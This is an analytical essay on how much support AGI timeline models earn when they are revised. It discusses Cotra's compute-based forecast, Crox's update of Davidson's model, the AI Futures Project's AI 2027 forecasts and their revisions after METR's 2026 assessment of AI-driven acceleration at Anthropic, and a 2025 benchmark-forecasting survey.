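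The slow rate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation six image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, partly because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built. Halving every 16 months corresponds to progress of 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's caution therefore explains about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the choice of paper explains the rest.

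Cotra had admitted to doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Alexander says in Cotra's defence that there was hardly anything else to use, and that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. But David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on Alexander's essay, pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also reported halving times of 25 days to six months on other, mostly harder tasks. So the paper Cotra used already contained some evidence for a faster rate.

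The corrected rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, notes that the standard estimate of about 3× a year rests on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. It estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025, with later training included. This range measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which may differ from how fast the best systems improve. One reader objected that most of the result comes from a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3.

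There may be no single correct rate of software progress. Epoch AI treats better software as a multiplier on compute, which works well if an innovation cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, does better than older designs at large scales and worse at small ones, so its measured gain depends on the scale.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

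A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander puts the distance from 2020's systems to the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. If growth stays constant,

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, starting in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crox's figure for Davidson's model | 2.5 | 30.2 | 2050 |
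| Alexander's figure for both models | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2041 |
| The same, with algorithms tripling each year | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Alexander's measured figure | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2031 |
| Crox's measured figure | 12 | 11.1 | 2031 |

Correcting only algorithmic progress removes eight and a half of the roughly ten years between Alexander's two figures. Most of the remainder comes from longer training runs, which Alexander says both models ignored. (Longer runs also cost more, so in Davidson's formula they arguably belong under spending.)

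The actual models don't hold growth constant. Cotra expected spending to slow as it approached 1% of GDP, which helps explain why the report's median was 2052 rather than 2041. Measured growth can't continue unchanged. Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but expects developers to reach a sensible limit of about nine months per run around 2027. Removing this growth from 2027 onwards delays the 2031 date by only about nine months. A slowdown in spending could cause a longer delay. Crox thought physical compute could keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, when the cost of data centres would approach $1 trillion.

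MIRI's estimate would change the answer substantially. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2023 and algorithms then improved by a factor of 16 a year instead of 3, supply would meet the requirement in early 2028. With a factor of 60, it would have done so in late 2026. Anyone who updates the model therefore has to choose among published measurements, and that choice acts as a free parameter even though each measurement is based on data.

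### Where the 2030 date came from

Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030, "which matches the current vibes". Crox's report shows that correcting the growth rates with those numbers moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

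Crox got the lower requirement by extrapolating from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024, at around 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that AI able to do all tasks would need about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 1% of them. Crox called the lower requirement more debatable than the other change and said the percentage was hard to ground in data. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios with different assumptions about the share of tasks and future growth, which gave 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, an average of about 2030.

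This is accommodation, because Crox used what happened up to 2024 to reset both the supply and the requirement. Those developments can't also count as successful predictions of the model. Other inputs also give about the same final date. In the simplified calculation, keeping the original growth rate of 3.6 and assuming that the requirement was six orders of magnitude away instead of twelve gives 10.8 years, which is again about 2030. In 2023, before Crox's corrections, one forecaster did something similar with Davidson's model, cutting the requirement to 3 × 10²⁹, and got a date in 2028.

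The corrected model gains little support from agreeing with current opinion about AGI, because opinion isn't the outcome and isn't independent of the model. A forecaster commenting on Alexander's essay wrote that reading Cotra's report and putting different values into it was a main reason for moving their AGI date from around 2050 to around 2030, and named Leopold Aschenbrenner as another person it had influenced. Recent progress also moves both the model and opinion, since the large training runs that raised Epoch AI's growth rates made people expect AGI sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corrected model had an 80% chance of agreeing with forecasters if it is sound and a 60% chance if it isn't. Agreement would then multiply the odds that it is sound by only 4/3.

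### What the corrected model has earned

The growth rates are more credible than a curve tuned to reach 2030. Epoch AI estimated them from training runs, hardware prices and model performance, and they would have been useful whatever date they implied. If algorithms had improved by 30% a year, the same procedure would have left Cotra's date far in the future.

One commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, some other input might have changed to keep the final date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to do this, because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and most of the other inputs turned out about right. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median to 2040, listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra described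 them largely as the result of further thought and discussion "rather than updates from events in the world". So there were several reasonable ways to get an earlier date, but that doesn't show that anybody chose the inputs for the date they gave.

Even perfectly measured inputs provide only what Worrall called conditional confirmation. Assuming that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches a fixed requirement, faster growth is good evidence that it will arrive sooner, but the growth rate gives no reason to accept that assumption.

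Other evidence supports part of the model's structure. In her 2020 report, Cotra treated computation as the main driver of progress and expected companies to pay for enormous amounts of it. Both expectations proved correct, which is strong evidence against the view that investors would refuse or that larger models would soon stop improving. It is much weaker evidence against the view that the same spending would produce better systems that still fell short of AGI.

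The structure also showed which quantities people should measure. Cotra named algorithmic progress as a weak point and let readers substitute their own values. Anyone who entered a faster rate in 2020 and published the resulting date risked being wrong, and deserves more credit than someone who made the same substitution in 2025.

Crox's version makes some predictions of its own that could prove wrong. In its central scenario, AI could do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, while the overall pace of progress barely sped up until 2028. METR found in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the prediction about pace was too conservative, at least for one company. The percentages are harder to score, because people can disagree about what counts as a task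 that AI can do.

### Which critics were right?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the best-known criticism, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It argues that the brain's computation is very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because AI systems will use computation differently from brains. Yudkowsky separately thought that Cotra's dates were too late, and had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though Alexander says this wasn't entirely serious. If transformative AI arrives by about 2030, those odds will have given the outcome about 5 times the probability that Cotra's 10% forecast did. If it doesn't, Cotra's forecast will have given the outcome 1.8 times the probability that even odds did.

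Yudkowsky also argued that new techniques would break the calculation. By his rough threshold, even an improvement within deep learning would be enough if it cut the compute required by more than half every two years. The measured halving times of six to eight months easily meet that threshold. However, the standard estimate uses data up to 2023, so ordinary improvements were already outpacing Cotra's rate before reasoning models appeared.

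Alexander thought Yudkowsky was predicting a bigger break with existing methods, and judged that none had happened. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, and letting models compute for longer before they answer, were exactly the kind of change he had meant, but that he had deliberately avoided describing them in the essay. Epoch AI finds that the 2024 speed-up in capabilities roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The published warning deserves credit for describing how the model could fail and roughly how large a change that would take. But it gave no date or probability, and readers can't credit a prediction that Yudkowsky kept private.

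Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that the report was a tool for informing timelines, not a complete method for producing them. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that its date was wrong, but it also means that a corrected date can't do much to vindicate the report.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would continue. Alexander thinks this was wrong, since AGI seems on course to arrive before that growth ends. But nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress, the input that caused most of the model's problems, rested on little research and a single paper. Because nostalgebraist didn't say whether the true rate was faster or slower, the remark supported wider uncertainty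 about the date rather than an earlier date.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the criticism that later data confirmed most clearly. With two more years of data than Cotra's report had, he guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than the report assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. In the simplified calculation, if algorithmic efficiency had seemed equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.3, 2 or 3 a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 22, 16 or 13 years, so a third of the probability would have fallen in the early 2030s. Cotra's report gave only 10% by 2031.

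### The untested requirement

Nearly all the corrections concern the supply of compute. Data have tested estimates of the compute required only at the low end. AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds, but transformative AI hasn't followed, so Alexander considers the anchor based on tasks of that length ruled out. We wouldn't expect to have AGI yet whether it needs 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ effective FLOP, so its absence doesn't favour either figure.

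Alexander thinks the choice of anchor matters little compared with the growth rate, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel and the most plausible one lies near the average. But training on tasks that take a day requires almost five orders of magnitude more compute than training on tasks that take a second. That difference moves the forecast by nine years at the original growth rate, slightly more than the correction to algorithmic progress does, and by nearly five years at the measured rate.

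Crox's estimate of the requirement uses evidence, but it depends heavily on Davidson's assumed gap of six orders of magnitude. Crox's conservative scenario assumes that 2024 systems could do 1% of research tasks instead of 2.5%, and that the gap was eight orders of magnitude instead of six. Together, these changes raised the requirement to 10³⁵, about 500 times the central figure.

Another objection, from Schneider-Joseph, became more widely known only in 2026, when Alexander repeated it in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about two and a half orders of magnitude (give or take one) less efficient than the brain, and used this estimate to convert the brain's computation into a requirement for AI. The estimate drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noticed that these comparisons would have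 given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals by their number of neurons, which might avoid part of the problem.

Correcting the growth rate makes this objection more serious. Twenty years of algorithmic progress at 30% a year amounts to 2.3 orders of magnitude, but at 200% a year it amounts to 9.5. A method that can't distinguish the algorithms of 2000 from those of 2020 could therefore be wrong by most of the distance the model is meant to measure.

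Moravec's forecast shows why a correct supply trend isn't enough to confirm a timeline. Computing power kept growing, but 2010 passed without human-level AI. Crox's central requirement of 2 × 10³² effective FLOP can be tested in a similar way. Developers would reach it in late 2029 if effective compute grew twelvefold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024. If they reach it and AI still can't do most of the work people do, either the requirement was too low or effective compute alone doesn't determine when AGI arrives.

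## What happens to a timeline model's support when it is revised after a miss?

Crox corrected someone else's model, whereas the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its own forecasts several times, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones.

The group published AI 2027 in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company fully automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence later that year. A separate timelines model, published with the scenario, estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

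### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

The model uses two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other estimates when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark, and then adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Critics mostly discussed the first method.

To get a date from it, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time, a target, an estimate of how much AI will speed up research along the way, and a shape for the curve. The authors gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They argued that an AI system much more capable than people would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. They also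 thought that very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do a 1,000-year task is close to being able to do a 2,000-year one.

The argument about infinite horizons is sound if such a system will exist. But it only implies that growth must speed up at some point, which could be after the superhuman coder arrives.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the last, then

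time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) ÷ r

With a first doubling of five months and r = 10%, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 50 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach an illustrative horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours).

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 81 months | 57 months | 41 months |
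| 1 minute | 101 months | 65 months | 44 months |

In the last column, making the starting horizon 15 times shorter delays the date by only three months. Lowering the 10% to 5% delays it by about 16 months, and nobody has measured that percentage.

### What the critics found

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the forecast barely depended on the starting horizon when growth was faster than exponential. A measurement gives little support to a forecast that would have been nearly the same if the measurement had been very different. titotal also objected that the authors had set many parameters by judgement, that several quite different curves fitted the data, and that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards.

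In a later exchange, titotal calculated that under the model's median settings, horizons would eventually grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so titotal asked what could cause such a jump.

The authors found a bug in how the code handled AI's effect on the speed of research, and fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections and some improvements of their own, the time-horizon method with author Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of November 2029 instead of August 2027. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors agreed that many curves fit the data, but they defended faster-than-exponential growth and decided they should have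 given it more than 45%.

These corrections are very different from the fudging Lipton describes. The bug was a mistake regardless of the date it produced, and fixing it moved the forecast away from the year in the scenario's title. Still, the forecast moved by more than two years after two outsiders read the code, so it had not been checked very severely before then.

The bug also explained much of the poor fit to the past. After it was fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve matched earlier time horizons much better, while the exponential matched them worse. The authors said the good match was luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. The match is therefore better evidence than one they had produced by adjusting the curve. They also cautioned that the match rests on one noisy trend pieced together from three sets of tasks.

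Another reader complained that the technical details were really free parameters tuned to the authors' intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. But the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's dates, which would be surprising if they had tuned it to match the dates they already held.

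### Views that came before the graph

A reader asked why AI 2027 did not just extend METR's exponential. Kokotajlo answered that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph in March 2025.

If so, METR's data were use-novel for the team's original views but not for the time-horizon method, which starts from METR's trend. Someone who cites both the team's judgement and its model as support for 2027 should not count METR's data twice, once for each, because the team built the model partly from those data and chose the model's other settings while already holding that view.

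The new data gave only modest support even to the original views. A seven-month doubling time suggested dates later than 2027, and the team needed faster growth to reach 2027. Kokotajlo recalled feeling slightly relieved when he saw the graph. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, mostly for other reasons, though Lifland says the timelines model played a significant part. METR may therefore have influenced the 2028 median partly through the model.

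### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The overall score was about 0.65, where 1 means that progress kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast.

That number depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The team preferred categories because most of the uncertainty about timelines concerns what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power. That is a sensible reason, but a less careful forecaster could have published a higher number.

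The individual results were mixed. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative descriptions were accurate, although the team admitted that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when it published the scenario.

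The time-horizon grade shows the problem most clearly. METR's measurements, using an 80% success rate, had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph the team originally shared, so progress expected in ten months took about fifteen. But that graph contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the April 2025 model itself, the pace was 1.04, or almost exactly on schedule.

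Both grades use the same measurements, so we can't tell from the data which is right. There is a good case for treating the published curve as the prediction, because readers saw it and could have held the team to it. There is also a case for using the model, since the team had fixed its code and settings in April 2025. But the central trajectory came from the subset of model runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the full model also included many slower runs. A score of 1.04 therefore supports the fast runs more than it supports the full model, which spread its probability over both fast and slow runs.

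A third candidate is what the team said it expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, which accompanied the scenario, explained that 2027 was still the most likely year for Kokotajlo, who led the project, but no longer his median, and that other team members had later medians. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which would mean the team expected reality to lag behind it. In February the team calculated that if the 65% pace continued, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, a period that includes Kokotajlo's 2028 median. The same score can therefore count as a miss for the scenario even though it fits Kokotajlo's own forecast fairly well.

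### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group had meanwhile replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April models had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again and changed how they set the model's target. They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives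 software engineers. The method tracks uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 counts as one doubling.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of an intelligence explosion | median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | median late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
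| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

The dates are less directly comparable than they appear in the table because they refer to different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher meets a higher bar, since the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that news reports of a delay contained substantial errors.

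Revising a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself, because someone who knew that their next revision would bring the date forward should have brought it forward already. But a model does lose credibility if it gives a low probability to what happens next.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the study that caused the largest revision. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

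The main public measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

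In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that another shape also matched the points quite well: a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump without the faster growth did not match them as well. Mowshowitz likewise notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased internal models make this hard to maintain. If the jump came mainly from building a larger model, it is weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic will improve in 2027.

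Readers cannot check most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, which may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. These are good reasons to take its conclusion seriously, though outsiders still have to accept that judgement largely on trust.

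### Keeping only the runs that matched

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

The August forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The team called the result very unexpected and said it put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

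The team then filtered the model. The AI Futures Model does not produce a single future. It draws a value for each uncertain parameter, calculates how AI progress would unfold, and repeats this with new values many times. The team kept the ranges for the parameters as they were, discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate, and read the dates from those that remained. It compared the answer with several simpler extrapolations:

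| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | median February 2027 |
| Simplified model that extends AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | late 2027 |
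| Extending employees' own reports of AI's help | mid-2028 |

All the team members concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Most of these five methods extend recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. An error in those data, or a temporary surge at the company, would affect several of them at once. The team acknowledged that self-reports may be too optimistic. It also found that the filtered model gave later dates when the runs had to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026 as well, because that implied slower growth than most of the surviving runs had.

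### What the surprise does to the model

Filtering is a legitimate use of Bayes's rule. If the model's structure and parameter ranges are roughly right, runs that disagree with a reliable observation should count for less, and the remaining runs show what to expect next. Weather forecasters could do the same with storm simulations once they saw which way the storm turned.

But filtering only compares runs within the model. It always leaves some runs, provided that at least one matches, and the surviving dates look the same whether 4% of the runs matched or 60% did. The low percentage is evidence about the model as a whole. If a rival view had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a probability of 20%, the result favours the rival by

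0.20 ÷ 0.04 = 5

The factor is at least 5 because the model's probability was below 4%. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now give the rival a probability of at least 83%.

The forecast should then combine both views:

P(date) = P(date | filtered model) × P(model) + P(date | rival) × P(rival)

Suppose the filtered model gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 90% chance, and the rival gives it 40%. With probabilities of 17% and 83% for the two views, the combined chance is about 48%. Using only the filtered runs would have left it at 90%. (The 90% and 40% are invented, and a rival that also expected rapid automation would make the difference much smaller.)

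So the size of the revision depends on which rival explanation gained support. It may be that the timeline model has the right structure but the team underestimated how much AI was already helping. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the August forecast was wrong partly because the team lacked access to the internal data and misjudged what AI could already do. Correcting that mistake would bring the dates forward without requiring a new timeline model.

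Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation, arguing that more computing power for experiments probably caused much of the acceleration. METR had found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but companies also use computing power to test ideas before a training run. If more of these experiments sped Anthropic up, progress could be twice as fast without AI being close to running the research. The filter cannot detect this, because it starts by attributing 1.7 to AI and keeps the runs that match.

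Not every competing forecast did better than the team's. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a speed-up of 1.7 gives no reason to prefer his forecast to the team's. But Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, which gave some warning to people who believed the company.

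The filter also treats an uncertain estimate as if it were an observation. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4, and applying it to the 1.4 for all developers gives about 1.3. A person who trusted the August model would have had reason to favour the lower part of the range, because the model gave 1.7 such a low probability. Because the public evidence is this uncertain, the forecast should move less than it would if the speed-up were known to be exactly 1.7.

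Even in the most aggressive version of the model, fewer than 4% of runs reached the required speed-up, so the February 2027 date depends on the edges of the parameter ranges and on how the team combined those ranges. Forecasters usually think less carefully about the edges of a range than about its middle. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the model's failure in its settings and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. Until they have one, it is hard to know whether the runs that reached the speed-up did so for the right reason.

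The December 2025 revision probably made this miss worse. It lowered the model's estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, but METR's assessment later suggested that the speed-up had been larger than the original scenario showed. The April 2025 version might have given November's result a higher probability.

That does not vindicate the whole scenario. Its central April 2025 trajectory had an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and in 2025 80% horizons were roughly a quarter as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, Astra's 80% horizon was about ten hours, roughly a year behind the trajectory at the recent rate of doubling. So in the same month, AI 2027 was five months too slow on research acceleration and perhaps a year too fast on time horizons.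 Crediting whichever version did best on each measure would repeat the problem of the two time-horizon grades.

### Does the revision risk anything?

Lakatos would ask whether the revised programme predicts something new and whether any of it comes true. Fitting METR's estimate earns nothing by this standard, because the team used the estimate to choose the runs. The new dates do expose the programme to failure, and much sooner than the old ones did:

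- The filtered model gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by about February 2027. If none exists by then, a rival that thought this nearly certain gains by about 2 to 1.
- The team expects a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. The August forecasts put less weight on this, so the two versions can be compared.
- Automation should make progress speed up further. Extending the rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November by the team's method for coding uplift would give about 3.5 by May 2027. The team did not publish that figure, but a view on which most of the acceleration was a single jump would expect something much lower.

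The 35–65% range for automating white-collar work is a weaker test. Whichever way it turned out, the probabilities that a member at 35% and another at 65% had given to that outcome would differ by less than a factor of two, and neither member could be badly wrong.

Some of the riskier claims may also be hard to score. It would be hard to check whether a company would rather lose its researchers than its AI, because no company is likely to face such a stark choice. The forecast also reasonably assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the team itself is calling for one. If companies slowed down a little and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, people could argue over whether the slowdown was substantial. Publishing a threshold for "substantial" in advance would make the prediction riskier and a success more valuable.

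Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people expect full superintelligence that year. If the filtered model's date is right, Mowshowitz's more cautious forecast will look too slow within months. A second METR assessment that repeated the same measurements and published more of the evidence could show earlier whether the acceleration is still growing.

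## Does a correct benchmark forecast support a forecast of AGI?

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters doubted that any particular time horizon would show that AI could replace a company's coders. Anyone who forecasts AGI from benchmark scores has a similar problem, because they must infer from test scores whether AI can do a job.

Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster predicted that AI would match human experts on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research benchmark, by the end of the year. The forecaster concluded that by 2028 AI would be able to do an AI researcher's whole job, which is what Aschenbrenner means by AGI. Even if scores rise as predicted, the conclusion needs three more things to be true. The benchmark has to track the ability to do research, an expert-level score has to be high enough, and no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, can hold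 AI back. So

P(AGI by 2028) = P(trend continues) × P(benchmark tracks research ability) × P(score is high enough) × P(no other bottleneck)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. With invented probabilities of 60%, 60%, 50% and 50%, the result is 9%. If the next scores land exactly on the trend, the forecaster might become 95% sure that it will continue, but the chance of AGI by 2028 then rises only to 14%. The odds that the trend continues have grown by a factor of nearly 13, while the odds of AGI have grown by a factor of 1.7. Even complete certainty about the trend would give only 15%.

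Multiplying probabilities like this can make AGI look less likely than it is. AI might reach AGI in a way the benchmark misses, which would add to the probability of AGI. The conditions may also be positively correlated. If the same training methods improve both test scores and real research, rising scores are some evidence that the benchmark tracks research ability. Raising that probability from 60% to 80% as well would bring the result to 19%. People who draw different conclusions from the same correct forecast often disagree about how much it should raise the other probabilities.

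### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.

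| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
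| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with Cybench the only large miss. The near-perfect FrontierMath result involved some luck, because the median forecast was well below the outcome before people learned of OpenAI's o3 model and somewhat above it afterwards. OpenAI measured the 24% starting score itself, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so its first and last scores come from rather different tests.

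The forecasters did worse on revenue, which they underestimated almost twofold. Part of the error came from the starting figure AI Digest gave them, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high, which it did.

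The survey provides little evidence about who is right about AGI. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts but scored about as well as everyone else. They averaged −0.014, against 0.059 for people who expected it later, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The later group was also not very sceptical. If half the sample expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, about four-fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s, so the comparison barely tests the views of someone who expects it in 2070.

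People can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress towards AGI. If both had given the 2025 scores the same probability, the Bayes factor between their views would be 1, so the scores would not support one view over the other, however accurate the forecasts were.

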